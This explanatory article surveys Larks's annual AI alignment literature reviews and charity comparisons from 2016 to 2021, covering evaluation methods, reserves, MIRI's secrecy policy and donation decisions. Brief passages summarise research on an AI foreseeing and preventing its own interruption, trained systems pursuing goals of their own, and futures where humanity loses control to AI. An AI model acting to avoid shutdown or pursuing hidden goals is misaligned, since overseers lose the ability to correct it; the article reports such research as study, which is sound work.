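# Larks's annual AI alignment literature reviews and charity comparisons, 2016 to 2021

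## Who Larks is and how the reviews judged organisations

Larks is the pseudonym of a writer who published a yearly review of AI safety research from 2016 to 2021. AI safety research, which the reviews also call AI alignment, aims to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophe. The reviews came out every December on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a related site with a long-standing interest in AI. In each review, Larks went through the year's papers by organisation, compared each organisation's output with its budget, and ended with a decision about their own donations.

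By 2016 several charities worked on AI alignment, and as far as Larks knew nobody had compared them. The two existing evaluations were both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for mathematical work on the foundations of agency. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work in the period, had made many criticisms of MIRI but still gave it $500,000, without considering whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Owen Cotton-Barratt had published reasons for a personal donation to MIRI. But Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford University, and could not properly donate to an employer, so the donation was weak evidence that MIRI was a better choice than FHI.

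Larks wanted to do for AI safety organisations roughly what GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, does for global health charities. Larks also modelled the reviews on the work of securities analysts, who read what companies publish and advise investors on which to back. The reviews were for people who had already chosen AI as their cause, and did not try to compare AI safety with other kinds of research. By 2021, Larks wanted the review to let someone who had ignored the field all year choose a donation about as well as anyone could without interviewing researchers.

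Larks disclosed some personal background that might have influenced their verdicts. They had a background in institutional investment, which shows in many of the arguments below. They had also interned at MIRI's predecessor, once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at many of the organisations they reviewed. In 2018 they listed the organisations where they had friends and those where they did not, and suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the second list.

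### Reading and crediting a year's papers

Each review drew on about twelve months of papers. Because the reviews came out before the end of December, Larks started the window in the previous December. The 2021 review, for example, covers 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Larks could only hope that output was fairly steady from year to year, as it would need to be for one year to be a fair sample.

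A young academic research centre can look idle for two years while its researchers are working normally. In December 2016 Larks found no published research on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.) CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later explained in a comment that the first postdoctoral researcher had started in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. They began finishing papers during 2017, and most of those papers then went to journals for peer review.

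Nearly all the papers had several authors, often from different institutions, so Larks divided the credit, giving more weight to the first author, who does most of the work in most academic fields. For example, MIRI got only part of the credit for *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, because Leike, the lead author, had been at the Australian National University. Where an author belonged both to a university and to an existential risk organisation, the organisation got the credit. Larks acknowledged that dividing credit puts an organisation at a disadvantage for having outside co-authors, when it should benefit from them if they help the field grow.

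Larks then asked whether each paper said something new about the strategic situation or made progress on a technical problem that a powerful AI would raise. Nobody can measure how far a theorem lowers the chance of extinction, whereas GiveWell can measure results in years of life and an investor can measure them in profits. When a reader of the 2019 review asked why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, another replied that GiveWell's explicit models need a large body of evidence, and that the effects of AI safety work will stay unknown for the foreseeable future.

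Larks compared output with budget by judgement and never calculated a number. In 2016 they listed the year's most valuable papers and noted that MIRI had spent about $1.75 million and FHI about $1.4 million. They had hoped to work more on a model of how papers lower risk, but in 2018 they wrote that they had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

Readers also cannot tell from a paper's absence whether Larks thought it poor or never got to it. Larks thought that a lot of weak work had entered the field, much of it amounting to the advice that machine learning should simply learn ethics, and that peer review did a very bad job of stopping it. They worried that if everyone politely ignored such papers, each newcomer would have to find out separately which ones to skip. But they disliked conflict and acting alone, and mostly followed the convention of saying nothing.

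### Replaceability, and which kinds of paper counted

Larks also judged each paper on its replaceability, meaning how likely it was that people with no concern for safety would have done the same work anyway. MIRI scored very well, since hardly anyone else would have produced its mathematics. The strategic papers of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group run by Seth Baum, also scored very well, because Larks did not expect anyone in industry to write them. Work on the safety of self-driving cars scored badly, since car makers have a strong incentive to fund it themselves. From 2019, Larks marked down safety research that also made AI systems more capable.

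Donors want work that is hard to replace, but they also want evidence that it is useful, and these aims conflict. Researchers who make today's systems safer can test their ideas quickly, but companies may well do the same work. Researchers who reason about superintelligent systems have few competitors but, as Larks admitted, ask donors for much more faith in theoretical arguments. Work can also be irreplaceable because others have considered it and decided it isn't worth doing, and the replaceability test cannot distinguish that case from real neglect. In 2018 Larks said they did not know how to weigh the two approaches.

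Larks valued papers with technical results most, because mathematics is hard to fake, impresses mainstream machine learning researchers, and accumulates, since a new theorem rarely makes an old one useless. Overview papers accumulate less, because each new one tends to replace the last as the introduction for newcomers. Yet Larks called an overview paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, arguably the best paper of 2016. It set out problems that mainstream researchers could work on. The paper came from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, so donors who agreed with Larks about it had no charity to reward.

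Larks came to value strategy papers less over the series. In 2016 they wrote that a paper by Baum, on how to promote safe AI without alienating the people who build it, had significantly informed their thinking, though they also wrote that "mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone!" By 2018 fewer such papers changed their mind. From 2019 they also suspected that people who are interested in the field or technically involved in it will write strategy papers whether or not donors pay for them, which is another replaceability argument. They made an exception for technical strategy, such as arguments over which of two research programmes is more promising.

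Larks valued mathematical papers more than prose ones but said that, as a non-expert, they found prose much easier to evaluate. Of one MIRI paper in 2016 they wrote "I didn't really follow the maths", and the later reviews carry a general notice that Larks had not checked the proofs. Their verdicts on the most technical organisations therefore rest partly on trust in the researchers and on whatever an intelligent outsider can understand about a result.

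Larks gave little weight to near-term AI issues. They expected private companies to make self-driving cars safe, because any accident would be local and the companies had strong incentives. They thought fears of mass unemployment were exaggerated, because new jobs had always appeared and an AI able to do nearly every job would raise the question of human survival first. They regarded the debate about algorithmic bias as essentially political, though with some connection to the problem of teaching machines human values. One reader in 2018 found this far too dismissive of bias and discrimination, but accepted that the subject might not belong under AI alignment.

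Some people defend near-term work as a way to draw newcomers towards the larger risks. In 2020 Larks called this a bad idea because it seemed somewhat disingenuous and might drive away people who could see that the near-term arguments were weak. They cited a paper that had rejected the precautionary principle for AI by refuting poor arguments about unemployment. They also wondered whether companies could deflect worries about extinction by pointing to their work on privacy. In 2021 they granted that near-term concerns might also lead governments to create institutions that could do useful work later, but this did not change their view.

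### Why papers mattered more than outreach or policy

The 2016 review covered published articles and left out blog posts, conferences and most outreach. Larks soon relaxed the exclusion of blog posts, and by 2018 was reviewing series of posts from MIRI alongside formal papers. The reviews continued to leave out most outreach. Larks explained that papers are much easier to measure, and that it is hard to know whom to credit when interest in AI safety rises.

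That choice made the Future of Life Institute hard to judge. Larks first meant to judge it by the research it funded and read more than 26 of the papers, but then decided that its main work was building consensus, for instance by getting leading AI researchers to sign an open letter. They thought the institute might be responsible for some of the field's new respectability but could not say how much. They did not assess the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2016 for a similar reason, preferring to say nothing rather than do a bad job.

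This approach rested on a theory of how the field makes progress, which Larks called a research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract new people. Those people solve some of the problems, and the solutions bring credibility and prestige that attract more people, and the cycle repeats. On this model, good technical work is also the best way to recruit people. In 2021 Larks wrote that this should lead a growing share of AI researchers to care about safety, and companies to adopt safer techniques because staff, managers and specialist investors want them to. Politicians and voters play no part in this process. Larks named China as one weak spot.

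That explains much of their hostility to campaigning. In 2016 Larks rejected the textbook argument for government action on AI risk, which is that developers put other people at risk without bearing the full consequences, so governments should step in with taxes, liability rules or regulation. On technical subjects that few voters care about, they argued, officials consult outside experts and lobbyists when making policy, so no useful policy will come before leading machine learning researchers agree that it is needed. Campaigning early makes that agreement less likely, because researchers may take it for ignorant technophobia of the kind they associate with protests against genetically modified food, and the field may split into camps as happened over climate change. Researchers who see safety as an imposition will then be harder to persuade to take voluntary care, which matters because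 the rules may not work. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation".

A commenter in 2016 replied that this makes sense only if things are already going fairly well. The commenter argued that someone who expects the present course to end badly should accept a riskier strategy with a larger possible benefit, and that success would probably require a good part of the population to understand the danger. The disagreement is partly about how likely the flywheel is to work, because a public campaign puts less at risk if the flywheel would probably fail anyway.

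Baum disputed Larks's premises in a comment on the 2019 review. He wrote that much AI policy restricts nobody and instead coordinates, harmonises standards or sets directions for research, so researchers have little reason to resent it. He also questioned nuclear power, the one case Larks could think of in which scientists had accepted strict safety rules fairly happily. Baum said that many scientists and engineers in that industry are unhappy with the rules, and that research on recombinant DNA is a better example because the scientists there supported the regulation. This corrects the history but supports Larks's main point that regulation goes better when researchers are behind it. The objection about coordination and standards is stronger, since Larks's argument is almost entirely about rules that restrict. Larks kept the nuclear example in 2020 and 2021, and added that the regulation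 had more or less ended progress in nuclear power.

### Track record against personal impressions

A donor could fund good researchers directly instead of organisations. In 2016 Larks asked why donors shouldn't bypass MIRI and pay Scott Garrabrant, lead author of its paper *Logical Induction* (2016), which they greatly admired. They answered that funding organisations keeps them accountable. They added that if only individual talent mattered, it would make little difference which organisation got the money, as long as the same people ended up with jobs. But if organisations differ in whom they hire, a donor still has to judge the organisations.

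By 2019 Larks was making a more specific criticism. They wrote that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to hold a "Great Man theory of investment", which meant finding a brilliant person who understands the problem and paying them. Larks feared that this sends money to persuasive talkers and the funder's friends, and attributed their own preference for past results to their background in investment. For the same reason, they relied mainly on public information, which readers can check and which does not favour people the reviewer knows. Larks acknowledged that they therefore missed whatever researchers shared only in private documents.

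Judging by results favours older organisations. Larks defended this by comparing safety organisations to companies. A start-up raises money from people who know the founders well, and turns to the general public once it has results that strangers can verify. Larks thought new safety organisations should likewise depend on donors who know them well, and that even those donors should give past results more weight than they do.

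In 2016 Larks applied the rule to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell had founded at UC Berkeley that August. CHAI had no record yet and more than $5 million. Larks reasoned that if CHAI produced little with that much money, more would probably not help, and that they could review it later if it produced a lot. They noted that this reasoning fails if there is a threshold effect, where $6 million is enough to hire a critical mass of talented people and $5.9 million is not. The argument also works poorly for organisations that never get a large first grant. A commenter who had worked with FHI and CSER said that GCRI was less well placed than some of the others to attract major funders, and so had never had the chance to show what it could do with a larger budget.

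Past results measure the average return on money already spent, whereas a new donation pays for the next piece of work. Open Philanthropy had tried to account for this by looking at papers from MIRI's recent hires, since new money would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this might be a mistake. Investors worry about companies that buy growth to hide a decline in the core business, and a charity's productive new staff might likewise hide a decline among the founders. Larks suspected that several effective altruist organisations had grown with diminishing returns but named none, and a commenter asked which.

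By the 2020 review, Larks had partly changed their mind about backing individuals and saw "a lot of merit" in it, though they still believed in it less than other funders did. They had also started asking organisations whether anyone important had joined or left, and found them far more willing to talk about arrivals. In 2021 they began asking each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. This drew on inside knowledge, but Larks thought it might favour well-known and well-connected organisations. The reviews emphasised published results throughout, which became a problem when MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private.

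### Reserves and room for more funding

A productive organisation may still have little use for another donation. Asking organisations doesn't settle this, since in 2016 none of those Larks invited to comment on the draft suggested that it was not looking for more money. As a rule of thumb, Larks preferred to fund either very small groups or relatively large ones. A very small group has unpaid or badly paid founders and no trouble coordinating, and it loses both advantages as it grows, while a large one has already lost them. Larks also watched for fungibility, where a donation may only free up other money and so add nothing to the work the donor meant to support.

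By 2018 Larks's main tool for judging organisations was runway, the length of time an organisation could operate on the money it already had. A shorter runway meant a more urgent need for funding. Larks calculated runway by adding cash to pledged funding and dividing by the next year's planned spending. In the 2019 review, MIRI had $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, a runway of about 1.4 years. CHAI had $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million, a runway of about 2.2 years.

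Larks called this a very naïve calculation. The result depends on how much an organisation plans to spend, so one with ambitious plans looks shorter of money than one with the same reserves and more cautious plans. In 2021, for example, AI Safety Support, a group that coached people entering the field, had $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000 in the coming year, a runway of about 0.7 years. At its 2021 spending of $170,000, the same money would have lasted more than two and a half years. In 2018 Larks had also subtracted committed annual funding from the budget before dividing, which gave a longer runway to any organisation with a steady income, but they dropped that step in 2019.

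Larks thought a charity could hold too much in reserve, because the money could be doing good elsewhere and because a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors of its value. In 2018 they did not give full credence to charities that wanted more than a year's reserves. A reader objected that an organisation that raises money once a year and holds twelve months of spending comes close to bankruptcy every year, while one with eighteen months would have at least six months to recover from a bad fundraising season.

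Larks replied that charities raise money in two waves, one in December and one over the rest of the year. A charity with twelve months of reserves at the start of December could fail to raise money in both waves and still be operating the next December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks conceded that this reasoning made them a donor of last resort, waiting for other December donors to give first, and that eighteen months was probably the fairer threshold. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 reviews all use eighteen months. In 2019, MIRI had slightly less than that in reserves and CHAI had well over it.

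Readers of the 2019 review thought even this was too strict. Baum pointed out that short reserves deter senior people with families and mortgages, who usually have better-paid alternatives. Another reader argued that an organisation with little money in reserve will pursue results that look impressive quickly. That objection is hard to answer because Larks's other main test already rewards whatever an organisation can publish within a year.

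### The hidden conclusion

Larks showed most of the organisations drafts of the relevant sections before publishing. In the published reviews, they wrote the final decision in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that MIRI becomes ZVEV. Any reader could decode it in seconds with a free online tool, but Larks wanted people to reach their own view first, and by 2019 "strongly" recommended this. Larks encoded only the donations and the reasons for them. The opinions of individual papers appeared above in plain text, and a reader who had read them could often guess much of the encoded text.

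## 2016 to 2018: from favouring MIRI to declining to fund it

Larks gave MIRI a large part of their donations in 2016 and 2017, because hardly anyone else would have done its work, but gave it nothing in 2018.

### 2016: MIRI slightly ahead of FHI

Larks published the first review in December 2016. Its title originally began with "2017", but it covers papers from 2016. At the end, Larks listed the papers they thought most valuable. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did not come from a charity. Two were MIRI's: *Logical Induction* and a paper by Andrew Critch on programs that reason about each other. MIRI also got part of the credit for *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The list ended with FHI's work with the AI company DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning system safely.

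*Logical Induction* is the best example of what Larks admired. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a rule for how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They imagined a market in which each statement has a share that pays a dollar if it is true, so that the share's price serves as a probability. They then required that no trader with a workable strategy could make unlimited profit at limited risk. Larks was struck by how many desirable properties follow from that one requirement. The paper also gave theorists an idealised reasoner that they could prove further results about before anyone had a practical version.

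The other two MIRI papers concern AI systems that have to predict one another. Critch showed that programs which search for proofs about each other's behaviour can still cooperate when their computing power is limited. Leike and colleagues described a set of agents that each start by assigning some probability to every other agent in the set, so none rules out a rival it may meet. Larks thought such questions were often easier to study in general than in a messy real system, and that researchers could start before the real systems existed.

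Larks was less sure about FHI's papers on interruption. Larks had thought that the researcher Stuart Armstrong was trying to design an AI that would not care whether someone pressed its off switch. The new papers seemed to cover only interruptions during training, and an AI could still foresee an interruption and try to prevent it. Larks trusted that the research programme made sense as a whole. They also thought it very valuable that a DeepMind researcher, Laurent Orseau, had co-written one of the papers.

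FHI spent about $1.4 million in 2016 and MIRI about $1.75 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it dealt with the problem more directly. Developers might build general AI just by adding enough layers to a neural network, and MIRI's plans might then be unworkable. But if MIRI was right about what safe AI requires, its work mattered more than FHI's, and Larks believed nobody else would do it. FHI was also hard to replace, though less so than MIRI.

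MIRI had already begun to hedge against the neural network scenario, announcing during 2016 that it would spend more time on machine learning. Larks thought this might be a mistake, since mainstream researchers could do such work and MIRI had less expertise in it. By Larks's test, MIRI could not become more relevant to real systems without becoming easier to replace. In 2017 Larks found that MIRI had changed direction less than feared.

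Larks also disliked some of what MIRI paid for. MIRI was paying for material on AI risk that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was writing for Arbital, a start-up that tried to explain mathematics more intuitively. Yudkowsky owned part of Arbital, and Larks later called this arrangement a clear conflict of interest. They added that they had expected Arbital to fail, which it did within a year.

Larks decided to give to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more for MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to GCRI, which had spent only about $170,000 that year. A reader asked why Larks was splitting the money. A small donor's gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar can do at a charity, so a donor who thinks one charity is best would normally give it everything. The reader suggested that Larks might be undecided, or might expect the review to move enough of other people's money to matter. Both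 explanations are plausible, given how close the comparison was and how many people read the review.

### 2017: what counts as a year's work

FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 comparison. Larks agreed but was disappointed, because FHI had an impressive list of publications and would have been a strong candidate. Larks still briefly praised two of its papers, including one in which William Saunders and colleagues trained a program to recognise catastrophic actions and block them while another system was learning. Larks was most impressed that the researchers concluded their own method would not scale. CHAI was not looking for money that year, so Larks wrote only a short survey of its work.

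MIRI had spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and was seeking money to increase its spending to $3.5 million by 2019. Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $3.75 million over three years, largely because *Logical Induction* had impressed one reviewer. Larks had already praised that paper in 2016 and refused to credit MIRI for it twice. Larks thought the grant was a good sign about MIRI's quality for anyone who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement, but that it might also mean a further dollar would achieve less.

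Several of MIRI's 2017 papers mainly explained earlier work more clearly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, for instance, restated ideas about decision-making that MIRI had developed over several years. When Larks asked MIRI for its top achievements, it pointed to results on its online research forum, including a solution to a problem about how agents in a game can form stable models of each other. Larks treated these results as work in progress and decided to wait for proper papers. Larks accepted that academic publishing is slow and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities cannot, but thought that donors and new researchers would find it extremely hard to evaluate results that nobody had written up.

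Larks wrote that someone who counted the forum results might think MIRI was speeding up, while someone who counted only papers would see "something of a 'down year'". Larks worried that MIRI might produce a lot of valuable work that outsiders could not follow, but donated anyway because they thought MIRI was a long shot but basically irreplaceable. So a year before MIRI announced its secrecy policy, Larks was already giving it significant money without having assessed what MIRI considered its best recent work.

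Larks did closely examine another of Critch's papers, on how two people with different beliefs could agree on the goals of an AI they will share. If both judge the deal by their present beliefs, the best agreement gives increasing weight over time to whoever predicts the world better. Larks thought this surprising result cast doubt on the assumption behind it, because people who turn out to be wrong about the world would presumably want the AI to use its better knowledge on their behalf, not to start ignoring them.

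A commenter replied that the agreement works like a bet. Suppose Alice is sure a nearby star system has more than ten planets and Bob is sure it has fewer. Both will accept an AI that serves Alice if she is right and Bob if he is, because each expects to win. The commenter explained why people might sign such a deal, but did not address Larks's doubt about whether signing would be wise.

GCRI stood out for its low cost. It spent about $117,000 in 2017, less than the year before, after its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. Larks called this "shockingly low considering their productivity". Larks learned a lot from Baum's survey of every project trying to build general AI, but wanted it to distinguish more clearly between DeepMind and much weaker groups. Baum had also proposed that people worried about near-term and long-term AI problems unite against those who were not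 worried at all. Larks objected that getting the near-term camp to stop criticising the long-term camp would be about as hard as converting it.

Larks also referred to their earlier criticism that CSER had put no research online "over several years". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER had been doing research for only about a year at the time of the 2016 review. Before that, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been its only employee, working part-time on fundraising and planning. This answers most of the original criticism. In 2018 Larks acknowledged that timing might explain the early gap and noted that CSER had published more than before.

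Larks still preferred GCRI in 2018, because they were not sure that CSER had produced more in total, and CSER's budget was about $1 million, compared with GCRI's $140,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh then listed 14 CSER publications that the review had not discussed. Most were on subjects other than AI, such as biodiversity, but Larks had been comparing the two groups across all existential risks, so the comparison probably undercounted CSER's output. CSER's budget was about seven times GCRI's, however, so GCRI could still have produced more per dollar.

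For 2017, Larks decided to donate significant sums to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a group with a budget of about $60,000 that studied when advanced AI might arrive. The group's main achievement that year was a survey of hundreds of AI researchers, most of whom found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could do much about it soon. Larks valued the survey partly for its forecasts and partly as evidence that concern about AI risk was respectable.

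### 2018: whether to pay for secret research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares, who led the institute, described its new research, explained some of the thinking behind the policy and invited software engineers to join. MIRI would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Larks had understood a year earlier that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its public programmes, but now nearly all of its research would be secret.

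MIRI's researchers had still published a few explanatory pieces during the year. *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, explained the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Larks found the series very intuitive, but thought that little of it would be new to people who knew MIRI's earlier work. Larks wrote that, apart from such pieces, MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018.

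Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. Research on making AI safe can also reveal how to make it more powerful, so publishing it may do harm. If donors support only what they can read, they pay researchers to release dangerous ideas, and careful researchers may avoid risky subjects. Larks thought that if safe AI required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and it was not clear that anyone was much better suited than MIRI.

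But Larks argued that donors cannot tell valuable secret work from no work. A group that publishes nothing may have failed to find anything, may enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or may be hiding something bad. Donors who accept "trust me" invite charlatans. Larks also thought that secrecy would discourage talented newcomers even if all the secret work was excellent. With its best results hidden, the field would look unproductive to people whom good papers might have attracted.

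Larks considered three solutions. Donors could safely trust researchers of impeccable honesty whose moral code they understood, but Larks did not think that MIRI's staff, or the staff of most other organisations, met this standard. Larks also asked whether donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. But employees might see nothing to report if their team was wasting its time in good faith.

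The most practical idea was for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but Larks knew of no such arrangement. Open Philanthropy was an obvious candidate, but its 2017 grant was based largely on a published paper, so it could not serve as an endorsement of the secret work.

Larks was asking their own readers for a similar kind of trust. In the same review, they wrote that GCRI had told them things in confidence that might have affected their conclusion. Larks had at least heard the information, and readers could check GCRI's published papers. But Larks was acting, on a small scale, as the insider in the kind of arrangement they had found missing at MIRI.

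None of the 28 comments on the EA Forum version addressed the argument about secrecy. Other donors kept giving. MIRI (2018) reported that its year-end fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. It is unclear from the total how many people chose not to give because of the policy, but hundreds gave after MIRI had announced that they would not see most of the results.

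Larks wrote that they had donated to MIRI consistently for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but that they could not "in good faith" do so in 2018. They added that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation, except perhaps FHI. The reserves were a weak reason, since Larks gave to CHAI despite estimating its runway at about two years, compared with about a year and a half for MIRI. The secrecy policy therefore seems to have been the deciding reason.

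### Where the 2018 donations went

Larks gave to CHAI and GCRI. They had reviewed CHAI in detail for the first time that year, and the quality and amount of its work impressed them. Much of that work was on how a machine can learn what people want by watching what they do. At FHI, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal this, because people are irrational in unknown ways and almost any set of values could explain the same actions. At CHAI, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues tried to get round the problem. They first watched people doing tasks with known goals, to learn what those people mistakenly believed about how the world works. They then used those beliefs to work out the same people's goals in new tasks. Larks liked the idea, though it depends on finding some tasks where the goals are already clear.

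Larks thought CHAI could make better use of new money than FHI. Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, and FHI seemed to need talented people more than money. It also did not answer Larks's emails about donations. Oxford's rules raised the cost of hiring, because the university required funding for a researcher's entire contract upfront. Larks chose CHAI, which is in Berkeley, despite a mild preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which they thought funders favoured too much.

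GCRI wanted to raise $1.5 million over three years, mainly to employ its part-time researchers full-time. Larks considered this a fairly safe way to grow, because GCRI already knew the people. AI Impacts planned to grow from about $90,000 to about $360,000 a year by hiring new staff, which was riskier. It already had enough money to try. Larks gave it nothing in 2018 but said they might well donate in 2019 if the expansion worked. Larks was torn about Ought, a San Francisco group that tested whether people could answer hard questions by breaking them into small independent steps, but judged its need slightly less urgent.

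Larks also passed over the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. It seemed to have enough money, and Larks worried more than with other groups that it might take risky action on its own. Larks associated the institute with negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, and considered that view absurd and potentially dangerous. An employee replied that staff held a range of views, most of them less extreme, and that they discouraged others who shared their focus on suffering from doing anything rash.

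In 2018 Larks also planned to pay individual researchers after they had done useful work. Larks disliked that researchers were either employed or not, and that funders paid in advance for results that might never come. Researchers would not have to apply, and the only condition would be that they had produced something good. Larks did not name any recipients or amounts.

The plan fitted Larks's preference for past results over promises, and it let them support people outside organisations without guessing who was brilliant. But a researcher who needs a salary now cannot live on a possible future payment, so the scheme would mostly help people who could afford to work unpaid. It would also not help secret research, since Larks could reward only work they could read.

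### The section that Larks removed

After the 2018 review came out, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in the field, asked Larks to delete the section about it. Larks complied "reluctantly", as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that the charity might be a good place to donate. Larks replaced the section with a notice that did not include the charity's reasons.

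An organisation could thus have itself removed from the comparison by asking, either before publication, as FHI did in 2017, or afterwards. Larks did not have to agree, since anyone may comment on published papers. But they relied on organisations for information about their budgets, reserves and hiring plans, and might have received less of it the following year if they had refused. They also had friends at many of the organisations, including FHI and the Berkeley charity.

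In these two cases, readers probably lost recommendations rather than warnings. Larks had called FHI a strong candidate, and the wording of the notice suggests that they had written about the Berkeley charity as a possible place to donate. Readers knew that something was missing only because Larks told them. The broader risk is that organisations expecting a bad verdict might opt out, leaving readers with too favourable a picture of the field.

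## 2019 to 2021: more organisations, grantmakers and conflicts of interest

Larks donated to CHAI again in 2019 and 2020, but a growing share of their money went to groups that fund or support other researchers. The field had many more organisations by then, and fewer of the best ones needed a small donor's help.

### More organisations, few of them short of money

The 2019 review has sections on 21 organisations, the 2020 review on 23 and the 2021 review on 31. Larks advised readers not to read any of these reviews from start to finish. From 2019, Larks put the explanation of their method after the sections on organisations and tagged each paper by topic, such as forecasting or decision theory, so that readers could search the whole review for one subject. They also added a part on grantmakers for donors who would rather let someone else choose, though they joked that these donors would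 still have to evaluate the grantmakers.

Many organisations had little use for small donations. Larks thought DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent safety work, but Google owned DeepMind and Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI, so Larks suggested that readers apply for jobs at the two labs instead of donating. Three of the newcomers in 2021 were in a similar position. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was a well-funded company. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, and Redwood Research, which tried out safety ideas on working AI systems, were not looking for donations.

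One reader of the 2020 review counted only four out of 17 organisations publicly asking for money, and concluded that AI safety was not short of funding. Others disagreed. A CSER employee pointed out that academic groups always accept donations, and another commenter said the Future of Life Institute lacked money for policy research.

### How four verdicts changed

Larks had followed MIRI, CHAI, GCRI and FHI since the early reviews. The table shows what each spent in a year and the cash and pledges it reported at year end.

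| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | spent $6.0 million, held $9.35 million | spent $7.5 million, held $13.4 million | spent about $7.5 million, held about $30 million |
| CHAI | spent $2.0 million, held $4.65 million | spent $1.65 million, held $3.9 million | spent $1.25 million, held $11 million |
| GCRI | spent $250,000, held $310,000 | spent $300,000, held $600,000 | spent $415,000, held $600,000 |
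| FHI | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Larks's view of MIRI hardly changed. In 2019 they again declined to donate because of MIRI's secrecy policy, in nearly the same words as the year before. In 2020 they wrote that MIRI had good people and that the little it released was strong, but that they could not endorse funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. MIRI had spent $3.75 million in 2018, and its chief operating officer explained in a comment that most of the growth since 2017 came from doubling the staff.

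The best published work was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them from FHI and OpenAI. They considered what happens when a training process produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Evolution did this when it produced humans, who want many things besides offspring. A trained AI could likewise end up with a goal different from the one its developers rewarded. Larks called the paper excellent.

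Shortly after the 2020 review came out, MIRI announced that the research programme it had launched in 2017, much of it secret, had been a disappointment. It wound the programme down, and most of its engineers left. Larks wrote in 2021 that this did not much change their opinion, since they had never given the secret work much credit.

The outcome fits Larks's warning that a group which publishes nothing may have found nothing. The programme may still have been worth trying, because good research often fails. Larks made the same point about Ought in 2019, writing that nobody should hold negative results against an organisation. But Ought published its results, so other people could learn from the failure. The question was also less urgent by 2021, because large cryptocurrency donations had left MIRI with enough money for about five years of spending, and it ran no fundraiser.

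Larks supported CHAI the longest. In 2019 its runway exceeded Larks's eighteen-month limit, and much of its work concerned near-term issues. Larks donated anyway, because CHAI was good at reaching mainstream machine learning researchers and there were few other ways to fund technical safety work.

Larks admired *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which addressed the problem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value. Shah and colleagues argued that a machine can still learn both values and biases in practice if it assumes that people act close to optimally. Their program did fairly well in simple simulated worlds, though Larks admitted they did not really understand why. The researchers also discussed using behaviour known to be optimal as a reference point. Larks doubted this would work,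 because people are often most irrational about the things that matter most, such as love.

In 2020 Larks thought that, of the first-class technical groups, CHAI could most credibly use more money, and planned to make it a significant donation. They worried a little about Shah, a very strong contributor, leaving for DeepMind, and about academic groups getting distracted. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $12 million, and the pandemic kept CHAI's spending well below plan. Larks calculated that it had 6.2 years of runway. Although CHAI was no worse as a research group, this mostly removed the argument that it needed a small donor's money.

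Larks also still criticised its work. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch described futures in which competition forces AI-run companies to sacrifice safety until humanity loses control and dies out. Larks replied that competition this fierce is normally very good for customers, and that companies with no profit to spare could not afford to build fortified compounds or antagonise the rich humans buying their products.

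GCRI lost its place with less comment from Larks. It had planned to expand in 2019 and took on a second full-time employee, but published less than before. It told Larks that some papers were about to come out and that it was putting quality ahead of quantity. Larks donated in case the timing was unlucky, but wanted to see more the following year. The 2020 review discussed four papers, all by Baum, on subjects such as asteroid defence and the use of AI in interdisciplinary research. Larks did not mention GCRI when explaining their donations that year.

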